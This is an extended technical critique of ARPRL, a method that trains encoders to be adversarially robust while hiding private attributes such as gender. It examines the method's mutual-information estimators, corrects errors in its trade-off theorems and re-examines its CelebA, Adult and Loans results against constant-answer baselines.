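Zhu and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 without labels, then trained a small classifier adversarially on its representations. Robust accuracy was 31.5%, about double the 15.1% they got from an encoder that maximised ordinary mutual information. Adversarially training the whole network with labels did better, at 40.5%, although Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such representations outperform adversarial training.

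They also cite *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, in which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn against maximising I(x′; z′) directly. An altered image contains both the original picture and the attacker's change, so I(x′; z′) rises when the model captures more of either one. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a separate estimator for each part, and use them to raise the model's information about the original picture and lower its information about the change. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255.

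| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| Same, plus information about the altered image | 80.3% | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| Same, plus the two separate parts | 83.4% | 44.8% | 39.3% |

ARPRL's robustness term resembles the one in the second row, which made the model less robust than adversarial training alone. That result may not apply to ARPRL, because its term acts on a representation and need not compete with a labelled loss. But ARPRL leaves out the version that performed better, and even that version gained only about a quarter of a point against AutoAttack.

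The earlier example with two features shows how conditioning on u changes the robustness goal. In it, y and u agree for 80% of people, and the attacker can change each number by up to 0.2. Let z be the sign of one feature. All quantities are in nats.

| Input | Feature in z | Leak, I(z; u) | Information kept, given u | Kept under attack, given u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = u, x₂ = 0.1y | x₂ | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0 |
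| x₁ = u, x₂ = 0.1y | x₁ | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = y, x₂ = 0.1u | x₁ | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x₁ = y, x₂ = 0.1u | x₂ | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, the robust feature is u, so it adds no information once u is known. The robustness term is zero for both features, and the other two terms favour the fragile x₂, which leaves robust accuracy at 0%. Without conditioning on u, the worst-case term would be 0.69 for x₁ and zero for x₂, so it would favour x₁, which is robust but reveals u. Optimising ARPRL's goals therefore sacrifices robustness when it is available only through the private attribute. In the second version, all three goals favour x₁.

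### Replacing each goal with a trainable loss

ARPRL estimates the quantity in each goal with a neural network. Zhang and colleagues use existing estimators and don't claim to improve on them.

**Privacy.** They start from an upper bound by Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*. It uses a classifier q that predicts the attribute from the representation, and compares its predictions on real pairs with its predictions on shuffled pairs, which combine one person's representation with another person's attribute:

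CLUB = E[ log q(u | z) ] over real pairs − E[ log q(u | z) ] over shuffled pairs

If q gives the true probabilities, this quantity is never below I(z; u). Cheng and colleagues prove that it is still an upper bound when q is a trained classifier, provided that q fits the real pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training q to predict the attribute helps meet this condition.

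ARPRL then drops the shuffled half. It correctly trains q by maximising the first half, but also uses that half alone as the encoder's loss. This turns the upper bound into the privacy game of the previous section, where the first half plus H(u) is only a lower bound on the leak.

For example, suppose z completely reveals an attribute split evenly between two values, so the true leak is 0.69 nats, and q assigns the correct value the same probability for everyone.

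| Probability q gives the correct value | Full CLUB | First half plus H(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | −1.61 |

The two estimates lie on either side of the true value when the classifier is good, but both are zero when it has learned nothing. Restoring the missing half would therefore not protect against a weak classifier, and ARPRL's attribute classifier for faces has only one hidden layer of 32 units.

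**Usefulness.** The textbook lower bound on I(x; z | u) requires a network that can reconstruct the photograph from z and u. ARPRL replaces it with the Jensen–Shannon estimator that Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) used in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*. A network h receives a photograph, a representation and an attribute, and judges whether the representation came from that photograph. With x̄ for an unrelated photograph and σ for the function that turns a score into a probability, the quantity to maximise is

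L₃ = E[ log σ(h(x, z, u)) ] + E[ log(1 − σ(h(x̄, z, u))) ]

This is the usual objective for a two-class classifier, and its value is not an estimate of mutual information in nats. For years the main argument for using it was that it worked. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, proved that when such a classifier improves, a lower bound on the mutual information also rises. If the classifier's average cross-entropy is 0.69 nats, the level of random guessing, the bound is zero. By their approximate formula, a cross-entropy of 0.20 nats means the mutual information is at least about 2 nats.

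**Robustness.** ARPRL estimates the worst-case information with MINE, the mutual information neural estimator. Another network t scores matched and mismatched pairs, this time of altered photographs:

L₂ = E[ t(x′, z′, u) ] − log E[ exp t(x̄′, z′, u) ]

Training raises L₂ by improving t, while PGD lowers it by changing x′ within the budget. MINE gives a lower bound on the mutual information between two variables when there are enough samples. After the PGD search, however, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst case. It may be too high because PGD missed the most damaging changes, or too low because t failed to detect information that is there. Dorent and colleagues add that MINE's estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

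Conditioning on u causes a further difficulty for both L₂ and L₃. *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling* (2020) explains that the mismatched examples have to come from the distribution for the same value of the condition. A woman's representation should therefore be paired with a photograph of another woman. Zhang and colleagues describe drawing x̄ from everyone. An ideal MINE estimator would then measure

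I(x′; z′ | u) + I(x′; u)

so it is no longer a lower bound on the first term. This probably does little harm in training, because the second term is at most 0.69 nats for a two-valued attribute and depends on the inputs, not on how the encoder represents them. Another formula in the paper is more of a problem. It shuffles x′, z′ and u independently, which would add I(z′; u) to the total and so reward the encoder for storing the private attribute. The formula given for the implementation keeps z′ and u together and avoids this.

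Zhang and colleagues concede that neural bounds on mutual information are "generally loose" and say that finding a tight one is an open question. They cite *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018), which shows that a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution cannot exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples. For the 150,000 training photographs in the face experiment, that is about 12 nats, just enough to tell each photograph from all the others. This limit affects the estimates of usefulness and robustness but hardly matters for privacy, because at most 0.69 nats can leak about a two-valued attribute.

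### One round of training

ARPRL trains four networks: the encoder f, the attribute classifier g, which plays the part of q, the robustness network t and the usefulness network h. For faces, the encoder turns a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels into 64 numbers. A round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 100 photographs with known private attributes and compute their representations.
2. Use PGD to alter the photographs within the budget so that L₂ falls.
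3. Update g to lower L₁, its cross-entropy when predicting the attribute from the unaltered photographs' representations.
4. Update t to raise L₂ on the altered photographs.
5. Update h to raise L₃ on the unaltered photographs.
6. After several updates of these three networks, update the encoder to raise the weighted total:

α · L₁ + β · L₂ + (1 − α − β) · L₃

The encoder thus works against g and with t and h. The paper's text describes the PGD search, but the published pseudocode leaves out step 2 and computes L₂ on unaltered inputs, so anyone who followed it exactly would train without adversarial examples.

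The privacy loss uses only unaltered photographs, so ARPRL doesn't train the encoder to hide u when someone has tampered with the photograph.

When the owner knows the task, ARPRL can add a term that rewards correct predictions of the label y from z, which requires another classifier. The term has weight λ within the usefulness part, so its weight in the whole objective is (1 − α − β)λ.

### Choosing the weights

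A larger α puts more weight on privacy, a larger β puts more on robustness, and the remainder, 1 − α − β, goes to usefulness. Zhang and colleagues suggest first fixing the remainder at a value that gives enough accuracy, such as 0.7 or 0.8. The owner then trains with three pairs of weights, one with α and β equal, one with a larger α and one with a larger β, and searches between them by repeated halving. With a remainder of 0.7, the first three pairs (α, β) might be (0.15, 0.15), (0.20, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.20). If (0.20, 0.10) gives more privacy than needed and (0.15, 0.15) gives too little, the owner next tries their midpoint, (0.175, 0.125).

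This search assumes that results change steadily with the weights, but training against an opponent doesn't guarantee that. It also needs a trustworthy measure of privacy at each step, and g's own accuracy isn't one.

The weights in the face experiment follow a different pattern. As α rises from 0 to 0.9, β and the remainder fall together, each from 0.5 to 0.05, so usefulness and robustness both lose weight.

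The first version of the two-feature example shows how much this can matter. Using exact information values, the total for keeping x₂ is

−0.19α + 0 · β + 0.50 · (1 − α − β)

and the total for a constant representation is zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, keeping x₂ scores about 0.03, so the encoder keeps it. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, it scores about −0.15, and the best choice is to discard everything. The real losses have different scales, so these weights would not have the same effect on faces.

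Training with each setting also takes a long time. On the face data, one setting took Zhang and colleagues about 15 hours on their graphics processors. Each pass through the data took five minutes, including three for the robustness term. Trying three starting pairs and three refinements would take about 90 hours, even with very small photographs and a small encoder.

### When the attribute is spread across the input

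Together, the privacy and usefulness goals require the encoder to keep everything about x except u. This is easy if u is a separate part of the input. For example, if a record consists of gender (u) and an unrelated detail w, the encoder can fully meet both goals by dropping gender and keeping w.

A photograph has no such separate part. Hair, jawline, make-up and clothing all hint at gender, but each also varies within a gender. Suppose ten cues each match u for 80% of people and are independent of one another given u. Someone who sees only one cue will often guess u wrong, but someone who sees all ten and goes with the majority is right 98% of the time.

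The table shows smaller cases, in which each cue has two values and again matches u for 80% of people. The quantities are in nats.

| Input | What z keeps | Leak about u | Information kept, given u | Most it could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and an unrelated detail | the detail | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| one cue | the cue | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one cue | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| two cues | both cues | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
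| two cues | whether the cues match | 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

When there is only one cue, the encoder has to discard all the information it carries to avoid leaking the private attribute. Adding noise is a poor compromise. If the encoder flips the cue at random for a quarter of people, the leak falls by 76%, from 0.19 to 0.05 nats, but the information kept falls by 83%, from 0.50 to 0.09 nats.

The choice of bound can make this conflict worse. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* derives one upper bound on I(z; u) that is also an upper bound on I(x; z | u), so limiting this bound tightly suppresses useful information even when that information reveals nothing private. ARPRL's privacy loss avoids this because it penalises only what the attribute classifier can predict.

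With two cues, the encoder can do better by recording in z only whether they match. This is independent of u, so z leaks nothing about u and still keeps 0.63 of the 1.00 nats. But z then doesn't help predict either cue on its own. If the first cue is hair length and the task is to detect long hair, the representation is useless, even though it scores well on both goals.

Mutual information doesn't distinguish between details that people need and details that they don't. In principle, an encoder meets the usefulness goal if it gives every photograph a different vector, because that preserves all the information, however scrambled. In practice, the network h must also be able to match photographs to their vectors, but matching doesn't require the features that a later task will use. The optional label term can protect those features if the owner knows the task in advance.

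## What the trade-off theorems prove

If a private attribute is correlated with the label, an accurate prediction of the label reveals something about the attribute, so hiding the attribute must reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues present four theorems about ARPRL, numbered 2 to 5. Theorem 3 is meant to prove such a loss for ordinary accuracy, and Theorem 4 for robust accuracy. Both are false as stated, although a small change repairs them. Theorem 2 is true but empty, and Theorem 5 is much looser than its proof allows. These criticisms don't come from a published critique, so each comes with a short derivation or example that a reader can check by hand.

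### The cost of hiding an attribute

The cost depends on how much the label differs between the two groups:

Δ = | P(y = 1 | u = 0) − P(y = 1 | u = 1) |

If 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000 a year, Δ is 0.20. Take any classifier that predicts y from the representation z, and write e₀ and e₁ for its error rates among people with u = 0 and u = 1. Then:

1. Within a group, the share of people predicted "1" differs from the share whose label is 1 by at most the group's error rate, since only wrong predictions can cause a difference.
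2. Between the groups, the share predicted "1" differs by at most the best attacker's advantage, since an attacker could use the predicted label as a guess for u.
3. The gap between the groups' true shares is at most the sum of these three differences, so Δ ≤ e₀ + advantage + e₁.

Rearranging gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ Δ − advantage

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* for predictions that reveal nothing about the group. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) state the general version in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, using the total variation distance between the groups' representations, which equals the best attacker's advantage.

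Suppose y and u agree for 80% of people in each group, so Δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table gives the classifier's overall error for four representations, first when the groups are equal in size and then when only 10% of people have u = 1.

| What z contains | Advantage | e₀ | e₁ | Sum | Overall error, equal groups | Overall error, 10% have u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
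| Nothing (the classifier always answers "0") | 0 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 26% |
| The label, changed for 30% of each group | 0 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| The label, changed only for people with u = 1 | 0 | 0% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 6% |

In the third row, the encoder reverses the label for 37.5% of the people whose label equals their attribute. Half of each group then gets a "1", so z reveals nothing about u. The errors add up to exactly 0.6, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Reaching 0.6 requires an encoder that can read both y and u from the input, so real data may force larger errors.

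The last row shows why the bound applies to the sum of the group errors. Overall error is an average weighted by group size, so it can be small even when hiding the attribute makes predictions for a minority inaccurate. If π is the smaller group's share of the population, the overall error is at least π(e₀ + e₁), and therefore at least π(Δ − advantage).

Zhao, Chi and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate Δ for two datasets. The task in Adult is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The task in UTKFace is to predict gender from photographs of faces. The last column shows the lowest overall error that the bound allows when z reveals nothing about the attribute.

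| Data | Private attribute | Δ | Smaller group | Lowest overall error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | gender | 0.20 | 32% | 6.5% |
| Adult | over 35 or not | 0.23 | 45% | 10.6% |
| Adult | education | 0.17 | 45% | 7.6% |
| UTKFace | white or not | 0.04 | 43% | 1.5% |
| UTKFace | over 35 or not | 0.18 | 36% | 6.7% |

These limits are low. Always predicting a low income on Adult is wrong for 25% of people, and the ordinary income model that Waheed and colleagues trained on similar records was wrong for 18%. The bound therefore doesn't rule out hiding gender in such records without increasing the model's error.

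The methods may lose more accuracy than the bound requires. Two of the methods that Zhao, Chi and colleagues tested have the same objective and differ only in how they update the networks. Both hid the attribute well, but one lost significantly more accuracy when privacy was given a large weight. At least part of that loss must come from the training procedure.

A shared representation also has a different Δ for each task it is later used for. An encoder that hides gender completely must therefore cause errors on every task whose label is correlated with gender, such as detecting lipstick.

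### Leaking no more than the label does

An owner can avoid losing accuracy by accepting some leakage. Zhao, Coston and colleagues train two attribute classifiers, one on people with y = 0 and one on people with y = 1, and train the encoder against both. If this works perfectly, women and men with the same label have indistinguishable representations. The attacker's advantage is then at most Δ, because anything that z reveals about gender comes from the label. In the example above, the task classifier could be perfect while the attacker guesses u correctly at most 80% of the time.

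This protects nothing extra when the label itself is revealing, so an owner might want z to hide u both overall and among people with the same label. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) contains a proof that such a representation is useless for predicting y whenever Δ is above zero. With a two-valued label, the reason fits in one line. If the representation reveals nothing about u once y is known, then

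P(z | u) = P(z | y = 0) + P(y = 1 | u) · [ P(z | y = 1) − P(z | y = 0) ]

Hiding u overall makes the left side the same for both groups. Since P(y = 1 | u) differs between the groups, the bracket must be zero, so z has the same distribution for both labels.

### An earlier bound with the same assumptions

Zhao, Chi and colleagues prove a similar trade-off, but they measure the difference between the groups' labels with the Jensen–Shannon divergence D instead of Δ. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two groups' label distributions from their midpoint, and in bits it lies between 0 and 1. Their two results are

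e₀ + e₁ ≥ D/3 − advantage

e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ (√D − √advantage)², if the advantage is at most D

In the example with 80% agreement, D is 0.278 bits. The table compares the smallest sum of group errors that each bound allows.

| Advantage | Δ − advantage | D/3 − advantage | ½ (√D − √advantage)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | below zero | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | below zero | 0.003 |

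The direct bound is never the weaker one. D cannot exceed Δ, which settles the comparison with D/3 − advantage. For the other bound, write a for the advantage:

½ (√D − √a)² ≤ (√D − √a)(√D + √a) = D − a ≤ Δ − a

The direct bound does not need stronger assumptions either. In both cases, y and u each have two values, the task classifier sees only z, and the attacker may use any classifier on z. The extra assumption that Zhang and colleagues object to in this work is part of a separate guarantee about inference accuracy. They also modeled their Theorem 5 on that guarantee.

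### Theorem 3 and the overall error

In the same notation, ARPRL's Theorem 3 is

overall error ≥ Δ − 2R · C_L · advantage

Here R is the maximum length of a representation, and C_L is the task classifier's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in z.

A representation that is the same for everyone disproves this inequality. Its advantage is zero, so with equal groups and 80% agreement, the theorem requires an overall error of at least 60%. But a classifier that always answers "0" is wrong only 50% of the time, as the first table shows. If y and u always agree, Δ is 1 and the theorem would require a fully private classifier to be wrong about everyone, but a classifier that always gives the same answer would still be right about some people.

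The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Zhang and colleagues correctly bound the gap between true and predicted shares in each group by that group's error rate. They then replace the sum of the two error rates with the overall error, which would require

e₀ + e₁ ≤ overall error

This is the wrong way round. The overall error is a weighted average of e₀ and e₁, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. When the groups are the same size, it is half their sum.

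Multiplying the right-hand side by the smaller group's share π repairs the theorem:

overall error ≥ π (Δ − 2R · C_L · advantage)

With equal groups, this is half of the original right-hand side, or 30% in the example, and two representations in the table reach it. The correct form was already in *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which Zhang and colleagues cite for one of their lemmas. In that paper, Liao, Zhao and colleagues study networks that represent each person using data about that person and their contacts. They bound the sum of the two groups' errors, then multiply that bound by the smaller group's share to bound the overall error.

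The factor 2R · C_L is a separate weakness. Suppose the task classifier C answers only 0 or 1 and gives each answer at least once. Then some representation z₁ gets a 0 and some z₂ gets a 1, so

1 = | C(z₁) − C(z₂) | ≤ C_L · ‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ C_L · 2R

The factor is therefore at least 1, and the direct bound Δ − advantage is at least as strong. (If the classifier always gives the same answer, both groups have the same predicted share, and the direct argument gives e₀ + e₁ ≥ Δ whatever the advantage.)

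In practice the factor could be very large. If z consists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, R can be as high as 8. If two people whose representations are 0.1 apart get different predictions, C_L is at least 10, which makes the factor at least 160 when R is 8. With Δ = 0.6, the right-hand side is then negative for any advantage above 0.004, which is the advantage of an attacker who is right 50.2% of the time on groups of equal size.

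The Lipschitz constant is more useful in an intermediate result that Liao and colleagues prove:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ Δ − C_L · W

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one group's representations must move to match the other's. Suppose z is a single number near 0 or near 10, in the same proportions for women and men, and being a woman adds 0.01 to it. An attacker can infer gender perfectly from z, so the advantage is 1 and the direct bound is negative. But W is only 0.01. A classifier that answers "0" near 0 and "1" near 10 has a C_L of about 0.1, so its errors must still add up to at least Δ − 0.001. Both papers go on to replace W with the advantage, which discards this information.

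### Theorem 5 and the attacker's accuracy

Theorem 5 limits how often an attacker can guess u correctly from z. With H for the conditional entropy H(u | z) in bits, it is

inference accuracy ≤ 1 − H / ( 2 log₂(6/H) )

The proof contains a much better bound. Let s record whether the attacker's guess is wrong. To someone who knows the guess, learning s is the same as learning u, so the uncertainty about u given the guess is at most the entropy of s. It is also at least H, because the attacker computed the guess from z. Therefore

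H ≤ h(error rate), where h(p) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the error rate is at least the value of p between 0 and ½ at which h(p) = H. Zhang and colleagues then replace this exact value with a simpler expression that is always smaller. The table shows what the replacement costs.

| H(u given z), in bits | Highest accuracy by Theorem 5 | Highest accuracy by the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
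| 1.00 | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.90 | 83.6% | 68.4% |
| 0.72 | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.50 | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| 0.10 | 99.2% | 98.7% |

In the first row, the representation reveals nothing about an evenly split attribute, so no attacker can exceed 50% accuracy, yet Theorem 5 only guarantees that inference accuracy is below about 81%. No bound based on H alone can be tighter than the exact bound. For example, if every representation makes one value of u 80% likely, then H is 0.72 bits and the best attacker is right exactly 80% of the time, as the exact bound allows. A computer can invert h in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use the looser formula.

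Zhao, Chi and colleagues had already proved the same inequality, assuming that the attacker's guess depends on u only through z. Zhang and colleagues use the same condition, though they present their version as having the advantage of needing no extra assumption. The condition holds automatically in their proof because they define an attacker as a function of z. Neither result covers an attacker who also knows, say, the person's first name.

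The theorem also holds for any representation, not just ARPRL's, and it guarantees useful protection only if H(u | z) is large. In their experiments, Zhao, Chi and colleagues calculated the guarantee by replacing H(u | z) with the cross-entropy of the best attacker they found, which can overstate H(u | z), as in the earlier XOR example. There, putting the linear attacker's cross-entropy into the exact bound would give a maximum inference accuracy of 50%, although a better attacker is always right.

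### Theorem 2 and robustness

Theorem 2 is meant to connect robust error (one minus robust accuracy) with representation vulnerability. For a task with two classes, it is

robust error ≥ ( RV(f | u) − I(x; z | u) ) / log 2

By the definition of vulnerability,

RV(f | u) = I(x; z | u) − min I(x′; z′ | u)

Substituting this into the theorem leaves

robust error ≥ − min I(x′; z′ | u) / log 2

Mutual information is never negative, so the theorem's lower bound on robust error is never positive. Suppose a representation keeps 0.50 nats of information about the input. If an attacker can remove 0.20 nats, the bound is −43%. If the attacker can remove all 0.50, it is 0%. Every classifier has an error of at least 0%, so the theorem does not show that low vulnerability is evidence of robustness.

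The theorem adapts Zhu and colleagues' upper limit on robust accuracy, described earlier with ARPRL's objective. That limit can be informative for ten classes, but for two it is always at least 100%. Zhang and colleagues set the number of classes to two, make both information terms conditional on u, and give no further proof. They also omit the assumption that all labels are equally common.

Conditioning on u would make the formula false with more classes. Suppose there are ten equally common labels, the private attribute u is the label itself, and z records only u, which no permitted change to the input can alter in z. The task classifier then has a robust error of zero. But z contains no further information about x once u is known, so the conditional version of the ten-class formula would give a robust error of at least 1 − log 2 / log 10, or about 70%.

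Vulnerability can be informative about two-class problems under stronger assumptions. Zhu and colleagues consider inputs drawn from two symmetric Gaussian clusters, one per label, and a representation that records only which side of a line or plane the input lies on. If an attacker can raise the error of the best classifier by 20 percentage points, the vulnerability must be between 0.020 and 0.082 nats. The paper's inequality has its two limits swapped. This result doesn't involve a private attribute.

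### Theorem 4 and robust accuracy

ARPRL's Theorem 4 has the same form as Theorem 3, with robust error in place of overall error:

robust error ≥ Δ − 2R · C_L · advantage′

Here advantage′ is what an attacker gains from the representations of altered inputs. The proof contains the same mistake, this time treating the sum of the group errors as the overall error. The constant representation is a counterexample to this theorem too, because altering the input changes neither z nor the classifier's answer. As before, multiplying by the smaller group's share fixes the theorem.

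The perturbation budget affects the inequality in Theorem 4 only by limiting which altered inputs are possible, and with a budget of zero, Theorem 4 becomes Theorem 3. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as an inherent trade-off between robustness and privacy. Even without Theorem 4, any lower bound on ordinary error also applies to robust error, because an attacker who can alter a photograph can also leave it unchanged. In the example with equal groups and 80% agreement, completely hiding u limits ordinary accuracy to 70%, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 70% either.

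The repaired theorem does have one consequence of its own for privacy, because it holds for every way of altering the inputs within the budget. If robust accuracy is 90% in the same example, the group errors add up to at most 0.2 under any alteration, so by the direct version the advantage is at least 0.4. People therefore could not hide u by making small changes to their own photographs, because an attacker could still use the predicted label as a guess. This again depends on y and u being correlated. If they are independent, Δ is zero and the inequality sets no limit.

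No theorem in the paper establishes a separate conflict, in which hiding u reduces robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, although some data do have one. In the earlier two-feature example, where the attribute is the robust feature and the label is the fragile one, an encoder that hides u completely can still allow 70% clean accuracy but only 50% robust accuracy. The repaired Theorem 4 gives an upper bound of 70% for both. Robust accuracy falls 20 points below this bound because the private attribute is the only evidence about the label that remains reliable after tampering, and neither Δ nor the advantage measures that.

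## Results of joint training and of combining separate defences

The theorems do not establish how much accuracy and robustness a joint defence loses in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested ARPRL on one artificial dataset and three real ones. They trained encoders with different weights on privacy (α) and robustness (β). For each, they measured clean accuracy, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, and how often an attacker inferred the private attribute.

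The artificial data are points on two circles of radius 0.25, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The task is to tell which circle a point is on, and the private attribute is whether the point is above or below the horizontal axis. On CelebA, the task is to detect grey hair, and the private attribute is gender. Loans contains mortgage records, and the task is to sort applicants into three affordability categories while hiding whether they are white. On Adult, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 while hiding either gender or marital status, which has seven values. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on CelebA and 0.01 on the other datasets. The CelebA budget is about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

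| Data | Private attribute | α | β | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | upper or lower half | no privacy term | – | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Circles | upper or lower half | privacy term added | – | 75% | 85% | 55% |
| CelebA | gender | 0 | 0.50 | 87% | 91% | 81% |
| CelebA | gender | 0.5 | 0.25 | 79% | 85% | 62% |
| CelebA | gender | 0.9 | 0.05 | 71% | 81% | 57% |
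| Loans | race | 0 | 0.50 | 45% | 74% | 92% |
| Loans | race | 0.15 | 0.425 | 39% | 66% | 71% |
| Adult | gender | 0 | 0.50 | 63% | 68% | 88% |
| Adult | gender | 0.20 | 0.40 | 53% | 63% | 55% |
| Adult | marital status | 0 | 0.50 | 56% | 71% | 70% |
| Adult | marital status | 0.01 | 0.45 | 47% | 59% | 57% |

Encoders trained without a privacy term leaked a lot. Zhang and colleagues say this confirms earlier findings that robust models can leak more. But they report no encoder trained with neither the robustness nor the privacy term, so their results can't show whether robustness caused the leak.

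Adding the privacy term lowered attribute inference accuracy on every dataset, but it also lowered clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their trade-off theorems.

### An avoidable loss on the circles

A perfect encoder for the circles is easy to find. It keeps only the horizontal coordinate. The left circle ends at 0.25 and the right one begins at 0.75, so a classifier that splits them at 0.5 is always right, even if an attacker moves each point by 0.01. If the points are spread evenly, the horizontal coordinate gives no information about whether a point is in the upper or lower half. The encoder also meets ARPRL's usefulness goal, because anyone who knows both the horizontal coordinate and the half can work out exactly where the point is.

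ARPRL lost 14 points of clean accuracy and 13 points of robust accuracy, and the attacker still did slightly better than chance. The theorems cannot explain this loss because the label and the attribute are independent here, so Δ is zero and hiding the attribute need not reduce accuracy. The loss must come from how ARPRL trains the encoder.

### Comparison with a constant answer

Accuracy is hard to interpret when one answer is much more common than the others. *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2017) lists about 23 CelebA photographs without grey hair for every one with it, so always answering "no grey hair" is right about 96% of the time. *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023) reports that about 58% of the photographs show women. The share is the same in the training set, which has 94,509 photographs of women and 68,261 of men according to *CAT*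 (2022). In Zhao, Chi and colleagues' counts for Adult, 75% of people earn $50,000 or less and 68% are men.

| Question | Commonest answer | Accuracy of always giving it | ARPRL's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair, CelebA | no | 96% | 81–91% clean, 71–87% robust |
| Income, Adult | $50,000 or less | 75% | 59–71% clean, 47–63% robust |
| Gender, CelebA | woman | 58% | 57–81% inferred |
| Gender, Adult | man | 68% | 55–88% inferred |

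A classifier that always gives the same answer is as accurate under attack as without one, and its answers reveal nothing about anybody. If the test sets have the same class proportions as the full datasets, always answering "no" on CelebA or always predicting a low income on Adult is more accurate and more robust than every ARPRL encoder on that dataset.

Zhang and colleagues could have rebalanced the test sets, but they describe doing so only for Loans. They could not have fully balanced grey hair on CelebA without repeating photographs. About 8,400 of its 202,599 photographs show grey hair, and the test set has 50,000 photographs. Even if all 8,400 were in the test set, leaving none for training, always answering "no" would still be right 83% of the time.

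The reported accuracies may be balanced accuracies, although the paper doesn't say so. If they are, always giving the same answer would score only 50% on grey hair, and ARPRL's 81% to 91% would be a real achievement. Balanced accuracy would fit the paper's 50% random-guessing figure for gender on CelebA, but not its 55% figure for gender on Adult.

The 55% is close to what an attacker would get by answering "man" for a random 68% of people:

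0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.56

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) compares attackers with a baseline that does not use the representation. The strongest such baseline is always giving the most common answer. On Adult, always answering "man" would be right about 68% of the time, 13 points better than the attacker's 55%. If the 70% baseline for race in Loans comes from guessing at random in proportion to group sizes, about 82% of applicants belong to the larger group. Always naming that group would then beat the attacker even at the smallest privacy weight tested, where inference accuracy was 75%.

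An attacker who does worse than a constant answer may still have learned something. Suppose 58% of the CelebA test photographs show women. An attacker with 57% accuracy then does worse than always guessing "woman", but its advantage could be anything from 0 to 0.26, depending on how its errors divide between women and men. At 62% accuracy, the advantage could be anything from 0.10 to 0.34. The table of results is therefore not enough to determine how well ARPRL hides gender, though the fall in accuracy from 81% to 62% is large enough to show that the attacker's advantage decreased.

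### Privacy and the loss of robustness

Robust accuracy on CelebA falls by 16 points as α rises, but this loss cannot be attributed to privacy alone because the weight on robustness also falls.

The reason is slightly subtle. In every CelebA run, usefulness has the same weight as robustness, so the encoder's objective is

β · [ (α/β) · L₁ + L₂ + L₃ ]

The factor β does not change which encoder is best. Apart from that factor, the experiment keeps the weights on robustness and usefulness fixed and raises the relative weight on privacy from 0 to 18. But Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, so β does change how far the encoder moves at each step. At α = 0.9, its steps towards robustness and usefulness are a tenth the size they are at α = 0, over the same number of rounds. The encoder may therefore have had too little training for robustness. A run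 with α = 0 and the other two weights at 0.05 would test this, but they don't report one.

Some of the lost robustness also reflects lost accuracy, since a classifier that makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs will usually make more under attack. The gap between clean and robust accuracy partly separates the two effects. From no privacy to the strongest privacy setting, the gap grew from 4 to 10 points on CelebA and from 5 to 10 on Adult with gender, but shrank from 29 to 27 on Loans and from 15 to 12 on Adult with marital status. These results don't consistently show that hiding an attribute reduces robust accuracy more than it reduces clean accuracy.

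Zhang and colleagues also don't say how much the results vary between training runs. The two Adult experiments give a rough idea. With α = 0, which removes the privacy term, both have the same task, budget and weights, and differ only in which attribute the robustness and usefulness terms condition on. Robust accuracy is still 63% in one and 56% in the other. That 7-point difference is more than half the size of the 10-point drop in robust accuracy when ARPRL hid gender.

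### ARPRL against existing methods

Zhang and colleagues also compared ARPRL on CelebA with methods that pursue only one goal and with a combination of two such methods. They compared the privacy methods at the same clean accuracy, 88%.

| Method | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Gender inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPFE | – | 88% | 79% |
| DeepObfuscator | – | 88% | 70% |
| ARPRL without the robustness term | – | 88% | 71% |
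| TRADES | 89% | – | – |
| ARPRL without the privacy term | 87% | 91% | 81% |
| The same, trained with task labels | 91% | – | – |
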